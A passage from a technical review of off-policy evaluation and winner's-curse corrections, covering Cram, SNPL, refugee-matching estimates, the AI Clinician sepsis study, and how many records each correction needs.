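Stability can also protect against an unlucky sample. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, propose learning a yes-or-no treatment rule on each of many subsamples and using the share of "yes" votes as the probability of treatment. If each subsample contains 1,000 of 10,000 people, any one person is in only a tenth of all possible subsamples, so replacing that person can change a treatment probability by at most 0.10. Voting makes the policy's true value vary less between experiments, and the average value is no lower than with a single subsample. But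 voting doesn't estimate that value, so the organisation still needs a separate evaluation method.

### How much precision Cram gains

Jia and colleagues compared Cram with data splitting in 77 simulated settings from a 2016 competition on estimating treatment effects. Each setting had 58 covariates, and each person had a 50% chance of receiving the treatment. Cram used 20 batches, while data splitting used 80% of the data for learning and 20% for evaluation. The researchers generated 3,000 datasets for each setting and tried five ways of learning a policy. The table shows averages over the 77 settings.

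| How the policy was learned | Standard error with splitting | Standard error with Cram | Reduction | Gain in policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of outcomes | 1.268 | 0.725 | 43% | 0.8% |
| Neural network model of outcomes | 1.261 | 0.764 | 39% | 0.6% |
| Linear model of treatment effects | 1.160 | 0.817 | 30% | 1.8% |
| Neural network model of treatment effects | 1.176 | 0.984 | 16% | 0.9% |
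| Causal forest | 1.337 | 0.709 | 47% | 0.3% |

On these averages, Cram reduces the standard error by more than 40%, as the paper's summary claims, for only two of the five learners. The policies improved by less than 2%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 94% to 95% of the simulations, so the normal approximation worked well with only 20 batches.

An 80/20 split also leaves little data for evaluation. When Jia and colleagues compared Cram with a 60/40 split instead, Cram reduced the standard error by less, and in a few settings its standard error was larger than the split's. But Cram's advantage in policy value grew, because a 60/40 split leaves fewer records for learning.

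They also reanalysed a trial in which 502 men with advanced prostate cancer received either a placebo or one of three doses of oestrogen. On average, the men who received oestrogen survived an estimated 1.1 months longer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers combined the three doses and looked for a rule that would treat only the patients likely to benefit.

| | Cram | 80/20 split |
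|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 58% | 57% |
| Estimated gain over placebo for everyone | 7.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Standard error | 4.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 90% interval | 0.5 to 15.0 months | −7.0 to 14.8 months |

The smaller standard error is an advantage, but the estimated gain is weak evidence. A 95% interval for Cram would include zero. The estimate also implies very large effects in opposite directions, and part of that contrast is probably noise. If treating 58% of patients adds 7.8 months per patient overall, while treating everyone adds only 1.1, then oestrogen lengthens life by about 13 months in the 58% and shortens it by about 16 months in the other 42%.

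### SNPL: a stable shortlist

*SNPL*, short for safe noisy policy learning, starts from a finite list of candidates, as the Bonferroni correction does. Cho and colleagues use the whole log to shortlist a few policies, then test only those on the same log. This would normally be invalid, as in the earlier example of an analyst who drops 95 of 100 candidates. SNPL makes it valid by adding enough noise to make the choice of shortlist stable.

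The user chooses one outcome to maximise and sets limits on how much others may worsen compared with the current policy. The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. It starts with a threshold of zero and adds Laplace noise of scale 2Bh/ε.
2. For each policy, it computes a lower confidence bound on how far each outcome is above its limit. It takes the lowest of these bounds and adds new noise of scale 4Bh/ε.
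3. If the noisy bound is above the noisy threshold, it puts the policy on the shortlist. It stops when the shortlist contains h policies or when it has examined every candidate.
4. It computes new bounds for the shortlisted policies, this time without noise. These bounds correct for the size of the shortlist and use a reduced error probability δ′.
5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, it returns the one with the best estimate for the main outcome. If there are none, it keeps the current policy.

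The reduced error probability is

δ′ = (δ − β) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n · ln(2/β)/2)).

Here ε is the stability parameter from the definition of differential privacy. A smaller ε makes the shortlist more stable but requires more noise. The number β, between 0 and δ, is the part of the error probability set aside for rare cases in which the shortlist reveals an unusual amount about the log. Outside those cases, a false approval is at most exp(nε²/2 + ε√(n · ln(2/β)/2)) times as likely as if the algorithm tested the same shortlist on fresh data. Multiplying δ′ by this factor and adding β gives δ.

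The other two parameters are B, the most one record can change a policy's lowest bound, and h, the maximum length of the shortlist. A larger h gives a good policy more chances to be included but increases the noise and the correction in the final test.

Cho and colleagues set ε = γ/√n so that δ′ doesn't depend on the number of records. With δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.1, the best choice of β gives δ′ = 0.081, slightly below δ. With γ = 0.5, δ′ falls to 0.035.

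The benefit comes from the shorter list. For the 5,898 tests in Cho and colleagues' case study, the Bonferroni correction uses a multiplier of 4.1 if the errors are normal. A shortlist of ten policies, each checked on two outcomes, requires 20 tests, and the multiplier is 2.6 even at the reduced error probability. Achieving the same margin with the correction for all 5,898 tests would require about 2.5 times as many records.

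### The text-message study

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on an experiment that a large technology company ran to decide which users should receive text messages. A new policy had to improve user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The permitted error probability was 0.10. The researchers drew 300 datasets of each size from the roughly 13,000 records they had not used to build the 2,949 candidate policies. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction and with splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose a policy.

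SNPL approved a new policy more often than any rival at every sample size, and none of the policies it approved broke a constraint. Its advantage was largest with bounds that hold at any sample size. With 8,000 records, its approval rate was more than 60 percentage points higher than the best rival's, which Cho and colleagues describe as a 300% improvement. With 12,000 records, SNPL approved a policy 99% of the time and the best rival 34% of the time, and SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher. The advantage was smaller with bounds based on a normal approximation. With those bounds, SNPL approved policies 50% more often than the best rival at 1,000 records, but the Bonferroni correction achieved a larger average gain at 4,000 records.

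SNPL did much worse in a simulation with 1,000 records where the differences between policies were easier to detect. The next table gives results for two candidate list sizes, with bounds based on a normal approximation.

| Method | 2,500 policies: approval rate | 2,500 policies: average gain | 500 policies: approval rate | 500 policies: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% to choose | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
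| Split, 50% to choose | 40% | 0.040 | 40% | 0.038 |
| Split, 75% to choose | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

Cho and colleagues explain that they designed SNPL for weak signals and long lists, but the amount of noise suggests another explanation. In the text-message study, each user had an equal chance of either treatment, and the theory assumes outcomes between 0 and 1, so the formula for B gives at least 8/n. With 12,000 records, γ = 0.1 and h = 10, the noise scale is at least 15 for the threshold and 29 for each policy, although no policy can improve an outcome by more than 1. Reducing the threshold's noise scale to 0.02 would take more than six billion records.

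With these settings, the shortlist depends almost entirely on the noise and on the order in which the algorithm examines the policies. The guarantee still holds, since a nearly random shortlist is very stable. But an organisation could get a similar result by picking ten policies before looking at the evaluation data and testing them at the full error probability of 0.10. The study did not test this. Random shortlists probably did well on the text-message data because the researchers had already used far more data to build a list of promising candidates. The simulated list came from an evenly spaced grid of cutoffs, so ten arbitrary policies were less likely to include a good one.

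### Dependent records and long trajectories

Both methods assume that records are independent, that each contains a single decision, and that the analyst knows the behaviour probabilities, as in a randomised experiment. Jia and colleagues say that Cram could be extended to estimated probabilities, but they don't work out the theory. Cram compares two treatments on one outcome and accepts any learning algorithm. SNPL allows more treatments and outcomes, but requires a finite list of policies and a lower limit on the behaviour probabilities.

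Records are not independent when the behaviour policy learns as it goes, because earlier outcomes affect later actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, reports notable gaps in the methods for such data. Jia, Imai and Li (2025), in *Cramming Contextual Bandits for On-policy Statistical Evaluation*, extended Cram to one such case, where a contextual bandit algorithm collects the data and the analyst wants to evaluate the final policy it learned. They proved that several common linear algorithms stabilise fast enough for the method to work, and found standard errors about 40% lower than with off-policy methods. A package on CRAN, the main archive for R software, covers both this version and the original.

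Long trajectories are harder to handle than single decisions. An analyst could put whole trajectories into Cram's batches, and each comparison would still use unseen data. But much of the gain in precision comes from records on which successive policies agree, and they rarely agree on every step of a long trajectory. If two policies choose the same action in 99% of situations, and the disagreements occur independently, they agree on every step of a 100-step trajectory only 37% of the time. The other 63% of trajectories add noise to the estimated improvement, and multiplying importance weights across steps makes that noise worse. The learned policy would therefore have to converge much faster than it would for single decisions.

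The obstacle for SNPL is that its noise grows with the largest possible weight. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, that weight can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The analyst would then have to cap the weighted returns at a very low level for a stable shortlist to be informative.

A more promising approach avoids multiplying the weights. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) studies treatment policies that researchers update as batches of patient data arrive. It fits a model of how a policy's future rewards depend on the patient's current state. The method weights each prediction error by the action ratio for that step alone, so the weights don't grow exponentially with trajectory length. The paper proves that the resulting estimate for the learned policy is approximately normal in large samples, and that the confidence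 interval built from it is also valid for the best policy in the class. This requires the learned policy to approach a single best one, so near ties could again be a problem. A poor model of future rewards could also bias the estimate, no matter how much patient data there is.

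## When does evaluation on held-out data still mislead?

Held-out data protect against estimates inflated by luck, but not against systematic errors. If a model has the wrong form, or a hospital never records how frail its patients are, estimates from both parts of the log share the same error. A search for the highest estimate tends to pick a policy whose estimate that error inflates, and the held-out data then appear to confirm the result.

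### Policies that exploit a model's mistakes

Suppose an analyst chooses a policy π̂ using one model and evaluates it with a second model, trained on separate records. Let R(x, a) be the second model's systematic error for action a in context x. Bastani and colleagues show that the model-based estimate then averages

V(π̂) + average over contexts x of Σₐ π̂(a|x) · R(x, a).

If the second model's errors are pure noise, R is zero and splitting the data is enough. But if both models overestimate the same actions, the policy chooses those actions because of the first model's errors, and the second model then overestimates the policy's value.

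In one of their examples, an analyst chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 with no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls steeply to 0 at the full dose. The log contains randomly chosen doses, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin. With plenty of data, the slope is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. This model explains 96% of the variation in outcomes in both training and held-out records. The analyst therefore picks the full dose, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 but the true outcome is 0.

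A second model trained on separate data would have almost the same slope and so make the same prediction. The usual accuracy check misses the problem because only 1% of the records have doses in the range where the line fails. The records close to the recommended dose would reveal it. In a log of 10,000, about 50 patients received a dose above 0.995, and their outcomes averaged only 0.25.

Such a sudden drop is unusual for a single dose. But Bastani and colleagues argue that real problems have many variables, so a model can be wrong in more places without much effect on its average accuracy.

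A more flexible model can fail too, because analysts usually regularise it by penalising complicated or extreme fits. In the second example, people live in place A or place B, and a person's outcome in either place is b · x plus noise, where x is a characteristic of the person. Nearly everyone in the log lived in B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters everywhere or only in B, and a standard penalty splits the effect equally between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts b · x in B but only half of that in A, which makes people with a negative x seem better off in A. The predicted gain from moving them there is about 0.20 · b, averaged over everyone, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on separate records would split the effect in the same way. Enough records from A would correct the mistake.

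Neither example defeats a doubly robust estimate with known behaviour probabilities.

### How common the problem is

The survey of *Management Science* papers by Bastani and colleagues also recorded how the 53 papers that relied on model-based estimates justified them. In 35 of them, the researchers evaluated the policy with the same model they had used to choose it. Twenty-five defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by showing stable results across samples. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the search for a policy.

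The survey covers one journal, and a language model screened the 875 abstracts before the researchers read the remaining papers. The survey shows that the practice is common in this field, but it does not show how many of the reported improvements are false.

### Refugee matching

Governments and resettlement agencies decide where newly arrived refugees will live. A matching algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns people to maximize total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Kirk Bansak and colleagues in 2018, and Narges Ahani and colleagues in 2021, used models to estimate that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

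Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the American data from 2018, with 43 locations. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place another 1,000. Each refugee's chance of employment was

½ · (effect of the refugee's characteristics) + ½ · (effect of the location).

Some refugees were more employable and some locations had more jobs, but no refugee was especially suited to any location. If two refugees swap places, one gains exactly what the other loses. So when every location is filled to capacity, no assignment can raise average employment.

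The model-based method nevertheless estimated gains of around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018. The false gains were smaller with two other types of model. Importance weighting was right on average over 250 repetitions, but its estimates varied too much to be useful for a single group of 1,000 refugees.

The 60% figure comes from using the same model to choose and evaluate the assignment, so part of it is the ordinary winner's curse. Bastani and colleagues also tried evaluation models trained on resampled training data. This reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and it didn't help for a penalised logistic regression. Because resampled data share many records with the original, the simulation is weaker evidence than the two mathematical examples about what happens with fully separate data. The researchers also say that their results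 don't prove the published matching policies ineffective.

They had sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it. In response, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the gains from the same 2018 data and assignments using other methods. The actual employment rate was 33.7%.

| Method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
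|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | Not given |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with weights based on how often placements matched | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data, different models and different ways of estimating the behaviour probabilities. The estimated gain was positive every time, and about three-quarters of the intervals were above zero. They conclude that the winner's curse didn't produce the original result. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models understate how much the best location differs from one refugee to another, which would make a model-based estimate too low instead of too high.

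This is good evidence that at least some of the gain was real, but its size is still very uncertain. The analyses reuse much of the same data, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The interval formula also treats each person's placement as independent, but agencies place families together, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

A randomised trial in Switzerland has since provided more direct evidence. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, compared algorithmic recommendations with ordinary ones for 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person. Over the first three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. In the 36th month, individual employment was 4.6 points higher, less than half the 11 points the 2018 study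 had predicted for Switzerland.

Matching helped, but less than the early estimate suggested. The winner's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial's stricter quotas by nationality, the algorithm's smaller set of variables, and the COVID-19 pandemic may also have contributed.

### Wrong behaviour probabilities

Importance weighting avoids the errors of an outcome model, but it can fail in a similar way if the behaviour probabilities are wrong. When the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, as with doctors' decisions, held-out data can't correct a behaviour model that has the wrong form.

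In the two-action log, the behaviour policy took action B 20% of the time, and always taking B is worth 0.70. If the analyst estimates that probability as 16%, each B record gets a weight of 6.25 instead of 5, and the estimated value rises to 0.875. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this error, because it is the same for every B record, but not errors that differ between contexts. With such errors, a search would favour policies that choose an action wherever the behaviour model underestimates its probability.

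The errors multiply over a sequence of decisions. If every ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is 2.7 times its correct value.

### Causes missing from the records

Even a perfect model of the recorded data can give the wrong probabilities if something unrecorded affected both the action and the outcome, which is called confounding. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes confounding as a core problem in intensive care, where the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail without writing it down.

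Suppose half of all patients are frail, and frailty isn't in the records. Frail patients survive 40% of the time and the others 80% of the time, whichever treatment they receive. Doctors give treatment B to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Survival among the patients who received A is then

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.72,

and among those who received B it is 0.48. Each treatment was given to half the patients, so importance weighting values "always A" at 0.72 and "always B" at 0.48, although both are worth 0.60. The held-out half of the log would show the same difference. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

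Randomised behaviour policies with recorded probabilities don't have this problem, because an unrecorded characteristic can't influence a random draw.

### Too few matching records

With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would by chance have gone where the algorithm would send them. Importance weighting can use only those records, which is why the intervals in the refugee study are so wide.

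A small number of matches can also make an interval misleadingly narrow. Suppose a treatment kills 5% of the patients in some group, and the log contains 20 patients from that group who received it. There is a 36% chance that all 20 survived. If they did, the analyst would estimate a survival rate of 100%, with a standard error of zero.

The worst case is a group with no records that match the policy being evaluated. Suppose 90% of patients are mildly ill and survive 95% of the time without treatment. The other 10% are critically ill. They always die without treatment and survive 60% of the time with it. Doctors treat only the critically ill, so overall survival is 91.5%. For a policy of treating nobody, only the mildly ill patients' records match. The estimate that divides by the sum of the weights is therefore 95%, which makes the policy look better than the doctors, but actual survival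 under it would be 85.5%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of the same effect in sepsis data, where a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a very high score.

### A changed population

Held-out records usually come from the same place and period as the rest of the log, so they show how a policy would have done in that setting. Suppose a policy is worth 0.60 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones. Its value is 0.56 if 80% of the patients in the log are younger, but only 0.44 in a hospital where 80% are older. An analyst who knows the new mix of patients can adjust for this by reweighting the two groups.

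Reweighting doesn't help if the effects of the actions have changed. The Swiss trial began in January 2020, with models trained on pre-pandemic data. The models predicted gains for refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. For those who arrived in 2022 and 2023, after conditions had largely returned to normal, the predicted gain was 3.0 percentage points and the measured gain was 3.9. Bansak and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they had warned before seeing the outcomes that the pandemic might weaken the predictions.

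### The AI Clinician

All these problems arose in a well-known attempt to improve the treatment of sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy from hospital records. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

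The team used two databases:

1. They built 500 models, each from a random 80% of 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital.
2. They scored each model's policy on the remaining 20% by importance weighting, dividing by the sum of the weights.
3. They chose the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.
4. They tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in a separate American database.

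The winner's curse can affect the third step because the bounds were not corrected for choosing among 500 policies. In the paper's results, the best lower bound was consistently above the upper bound for the doctors' own policy once the team had built enough models. But the best bound would tend to rise with the number of models anyway.

The second database avoided this problem, since the team had already chosen the policy before testing it there. The median estimate on that database was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. An average of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would have died, compared with the 16.4% who actually did. It would be remarkable if changing the doses of two existing treatments halved deaths.

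Evaluating a policy on a second database doesn't solve the problem of having few records that match its choices. The team assumed that the AI policy would choose its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Other things being equal, a single disagreement with the doctors therefore made a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. Patients had up to 18 decisions each, and doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time, so a small and unusual group of patients may have largely determined the estimate.

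The result also depended on how the team modelled the doctors. When they kept the AI policy fixed and tried 500 estimates of the doctors' behaviour, the policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of them.

The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Confounding could produce this pattern, because patients who are harder to treat may receive more unusual doses. The comparison also averaged the differences between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

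### Criticism and later evidence

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) tried to reproduce the AI Clinician work with fewer patients and a different model. In most runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi et al., 2019) replied that the method evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients, those who needed no drugs. It argued that the AI policy couldn't have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

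This explains the no-drug policy's score, but it doesn't show that the AI policy's score is sound. The weights could still have been larger for healthier patients among those who received drugs.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a related criticism from 2019 that the method might recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Common treatments have reliably poor results in this group because so many of the patients die, but a rare treatment can look much better by chance. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had limited the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

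That leaves 237 states in which the recommended action was rarer. The original paper excluded only transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and five is a small sample. If 80% of patients survive regardless of treatment, there is a 33% chance that all five patients given a particular treatment survived.

Jeter and colleagues also questioned the quality of the second database, from which Komorowski's team had excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units. Komorowski's team replied that it had set the exclusion criteria in advance and removed units with unreliable records. It agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and described its system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The original paper had also called for clinical trials.

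Later researchers examined how the system might behave outside the original data. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* defined four clinical hazards and a set of unsafe scenarios for it. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked whether it could work in emergency departments, where much sepsis treatment begins. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey, reports that fewer than 1% of the patients in that study had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. A policy learned in intensive care would have had little of the information it needs.

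*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer sepsis system. On 6,928 held-out patients, importance weighting gave its policy a significantly higher estimated value than the doctors' own. But the advantage disappeared for patients whose reasonable treatment options varied widely and for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. In both of these complex groups, the policy's estimates were slightly but not significantly worse than the doctors' results.

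The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and had an expert panel rate the possible treatments. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, whereas always following the system's top recommendation would have led to one 31.8% of the time. The system's average result on held-out data was favourable even though its advice was poor in the cases where doctors were most likely to want help.

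Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, because they often improved on poor advice. The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant. But the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% shows that even an accurate estimate of the system's own policy could be a poor guide to results in a hospital, where doctors decide how to use the advice.

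## Which correction needs the least data?

Corrections for the winner's curse deal with luck, not systematic errors. Where luck is the main problem, an organisation can compare the corrections by how many records each one needs.

### A common scale

A single policy fixed in advance has a margin of 1.645 × SE at δ = 0.05, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a correction raises the multiplier from 1.645 to z, the organisation can restore the original margin by collecting

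(z / 1.645)²

times as many records. For ten candidates, the Bonferroni multiplier is 2.576, so the factor is 2.45. Data splitting keeps the multiplier at 1.645 but tests the policy on only a fraction f of the records, so it needs 1/f times as many.

| Method | Times as many records for the same margin |
|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | 1 |
| Split, 80% for the test | 1.25 |
| Split, 50% for the test | 2 |
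| Split, 80% for the test, three candidates tested | 2.1 |
| Bonferroni, 10 candidates | 2.45 |
| Bonferroni, 100 candidates | 4.0 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 candidates | 5.6 |

At δ = 0.05, a half-split and a Bonferroni correction give the same margin when there are five candidates. The half-split's multiplier is 1.645 × √2 = 2.326, and a normal error exceeds 2.326 standard errors 1% of the time, which equals δ/K when K = 5. With more than five candidates, the half-split gives the narrower margin. A stricter error rate favors the Bonferroni correction, and at δ = 0.01 the margins are equal at 20 candidates.

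The fourth row of the table is a compromise like the one in CSPI-MT. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) recommends a similar approach for prediction models.

### Why the narrowest margin can lose

The margin measures only how precisely the organisation can test its chosen policy. Splitting the data also makes the choice worse, as in the JOBSTART simulations, where it lowered the true effect at the selected site by about 26%. A fairer comparison would count the records the organisation needs both to choose the best candidate and to approve it.

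Suppose one candidate is worth 0.55, all the others are worth 0.50, and their errors are independent. If someone had named the best candidate in advance, it would pass 80% of the time with 10,000 records. The next table shows how many records each method needs to match that margin, and how many to match that 80% chance.

| Number of candidates | Bonferroni: same margin | Bonferroni: same chance of success | Half-split: same margin | Half-split: same chance of success |
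|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,500 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The half-split has the narrower margin in both rows but needs more records to succeed. With 20,000 records, the half used for selection identifies the best of ten candidates 81% of the time, but the best of 100 only 50%. The Bonferroni correction does better on the second measure because it doesn't need to restore the original margin. With 28,000 records, its wider margin is still small enough for a policy worth 0.55 to pass 80% of the time.

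Other comparisons gave similar results. In all 14 of David Cox's comparisons that Vovk reproduces, an exact test on all the data beat all three splits, although Cox still considered splitting fairly efficient, at about 80%. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, simulated a randomised trial with 500 matched pairs and 100 outcomes, only one of which the treatment affected. A Bonferroni correction beat a split that used a third of the data to choose an outcome, whatever the effect size. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) finds that, in large samples, even the best split and screening threshold can't detect smaller effects than a plain Bonferroni correction can.

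In some problems, every method needs more data when there are more policies to choose from. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) proves this for K policies that each always take a different action, where at most one policy is safe. For any method that reliably finds and certifies the safe policy, the number of records needed must grow with the logarithm of K. This limit applies to data splitting too. The final test doesn't depend on K, but finding the right policy in a longer list takes more selection data.

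### When splitting wins

Splitting can win when the candidates are highly correlated. Take the same 100 candidates, but suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.9, as policies with neighbouring thresholds might. Most of the luck is now shared, so it cancels when the organisation compares candidates, and a small selection set is enough to find the best one. For the same 80% chance of success, the methods need approximately:

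- 27,000 records with a Bonferroni correction
- 17,000 with a sup-t band, which takes the correlation into account
- 14,000 with an 80/20 split

The conditional method for winners would need even fewer records, about 10,000. It uses all the data, and the best candidate's lead is large compared with the luck that the candidates don't share. But this depends on a good estimate of the correlations and on approximately normal errors.

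*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which also uses all the data and adapts to the size of the winner's lead. It needs no assumption about how the errors are related. When all the candidates tie, its interval is as wide as a fully simultaneous one, and it approaches the ordinary interval as the lead grows. However, the formula implies that the lower end of the interval, which matters for approving a policy, responds slowly to the lead. With ten candidates and independent errors, the lower end doesn't move until the winner leads by about 11 standard errors.

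Splitting also has an advantage when many candidates have almost no chance of passing. Small repeated the simulation for an observational study, in which people who look alike in the records may differ in unrecorded ways. The test allowed for unrecorded differences that could triple one person's odds of treatment relative to another's. Splitting beat the Bonferroni correction at every effect size. This test is so demanding that outcomes the treatment doesn't affect almost never pass, but the Bonferroni correction still adjusts for all 100 outcomes, while splitting removes most of the unaffected ones before the test. Splitting also loses little by testing on fewer records, because more data can't remove the uncertainty about unrecorded differences.

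The number of hypotheses also affects which correction needs the least data. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) uses each half of the data to plan a test on the other half. In its simulations with 10 hypotheses, this method was less powerful than a Bonferroni correction, but it was more powerful with 100, 250 or 500. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) chooses the fraction of data to set aside instead of using a conventional one. This generally beat the Bonferroni correction when the possible hidden bias was large and did about as well when it was small. The conventional split did worse than both.

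These results are relevant to hospital logs, but matter less for a website that randomises its actions.

Splitting the data has the clearest advantage when researchers search without a fixed list of hypotheses. Small describes a study that used 132,786 matched pairs of births to examine the effects of closing maternity units in Philadelphia. The researchers explored 45 outcomes in 10% of the data and discussed the results with doctors. They had expected more caesarean sections but instead saw signs of more skeletal birth injuries, and only in the first three years. In the other 90%, the closures raised the odds of such injuries by an estimated 67% (95% interval 40% to 99%). A Bonferroni correction would have required listing every outcome and period in advance.

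Splitting needs individual records. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) notes that splitting isn't always possible in winner's curse problems. For example, an analyst who has only a published table of estimates and standard errors can't split the data, but could still use the conditional or hybrid method.

### Large importance weights

The factors in the first table assume normal errors, which is often unrealistic for importance-weighted data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) warns that a weighted estimate can have infinite variance, in which case the normal approximation fails however large the log is.

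An empirical Bernstein bound avoids the normal approximation, and its margin depends on K and n only through the ratio ln(2K/δ)/n, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1. The factor for testing K candidates instead of one is therefore

ln(2K/δ) / ln(2/δ),

which is 1.6 for 10 candidates, 2.2 for 100 and 2.9 for 1,000. A half-split still needs twice as many records, so the break-even point rises from 5 candidates to 2/δ = 40. With Hoeffding's inequality it is 1/δ = 20.

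However, the bound itself needs a lot of data. For the candidate whose largest weight was 100, the normal margin was 0.14 with 10,000 records. An empirical Bernstein bound needs about 39,000 records to reach the same margin for one policy, and about 87,000 for 100 policies.

Long sequences need far more data. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives an example in which the behaviour policy takes each action with a probability just above 0.1. After ten steps, a trajectory's weight can be around 10¹⁰. It would then take about 2.6 trillion trajectories to shrink the part of the empirical Bernstein margin that depends on the largest weight to 0.033, and no correction for multiple testing would change that number much.

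The amount of data needed can also depend on what the organisation stores. Bourigault and Bourigault consider a requirement that at least 99% of requests stay within a cost budget. If the log keeps, for each policy, only the weighted records of requests that stayed within the budget, it no longer shows which action caused each failure. Certifying a policy can then take about 99 times as many records, ignoring constant factors. Storing two more totals for each policy, the sum of its weights and the sum of their squares, is enough to recover a bound based on the failures.

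### Which method works best for which goal

An organisation may want to choose a good policy, forecast its value or prove that it is better than the current one. One method may not suit all three goals, because the winner's bias and its regret are linked but different. Berman and colleagues tested this in simulated randomised experiments with two treatments.

Each experiment had between 20 and 100 participants, and the researchers repeated each setting 20,000 times. The true difference between the treatments ranged from 0 to 1 standard deviation of individual outcomes (Cohen's d). They compared the uncorrected estimate with nine corrections, including sample splitting, cross-fitting, the hybrid method, shrinkage towards the overall average, and several kinds of bootstrap. A bootstrap correction resamples the data many times, picks a winner each time, and subtracts the winners' average overshoot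 from the original estimate.

They also developed a confidence interval based on empirical likelihood. It contains values of the best treatment's mean that fit some reweighting of the observed data, and its cut-off is different when the two treatments appear to be tied.

Another simulation imitated experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing websites. The simulation had 5,700 visitors, 2 to 10 versions of a page, and a yes-or-no outcome. Most versions had no effect. The table shows the methods that did best.

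| Setting | Bias in forecasting the winner's own value | Squared error | Interval coverage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference (d = 0) | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Sample splitting | Always zero |
| Small or moderate (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or uncorrected | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Uncorrected |
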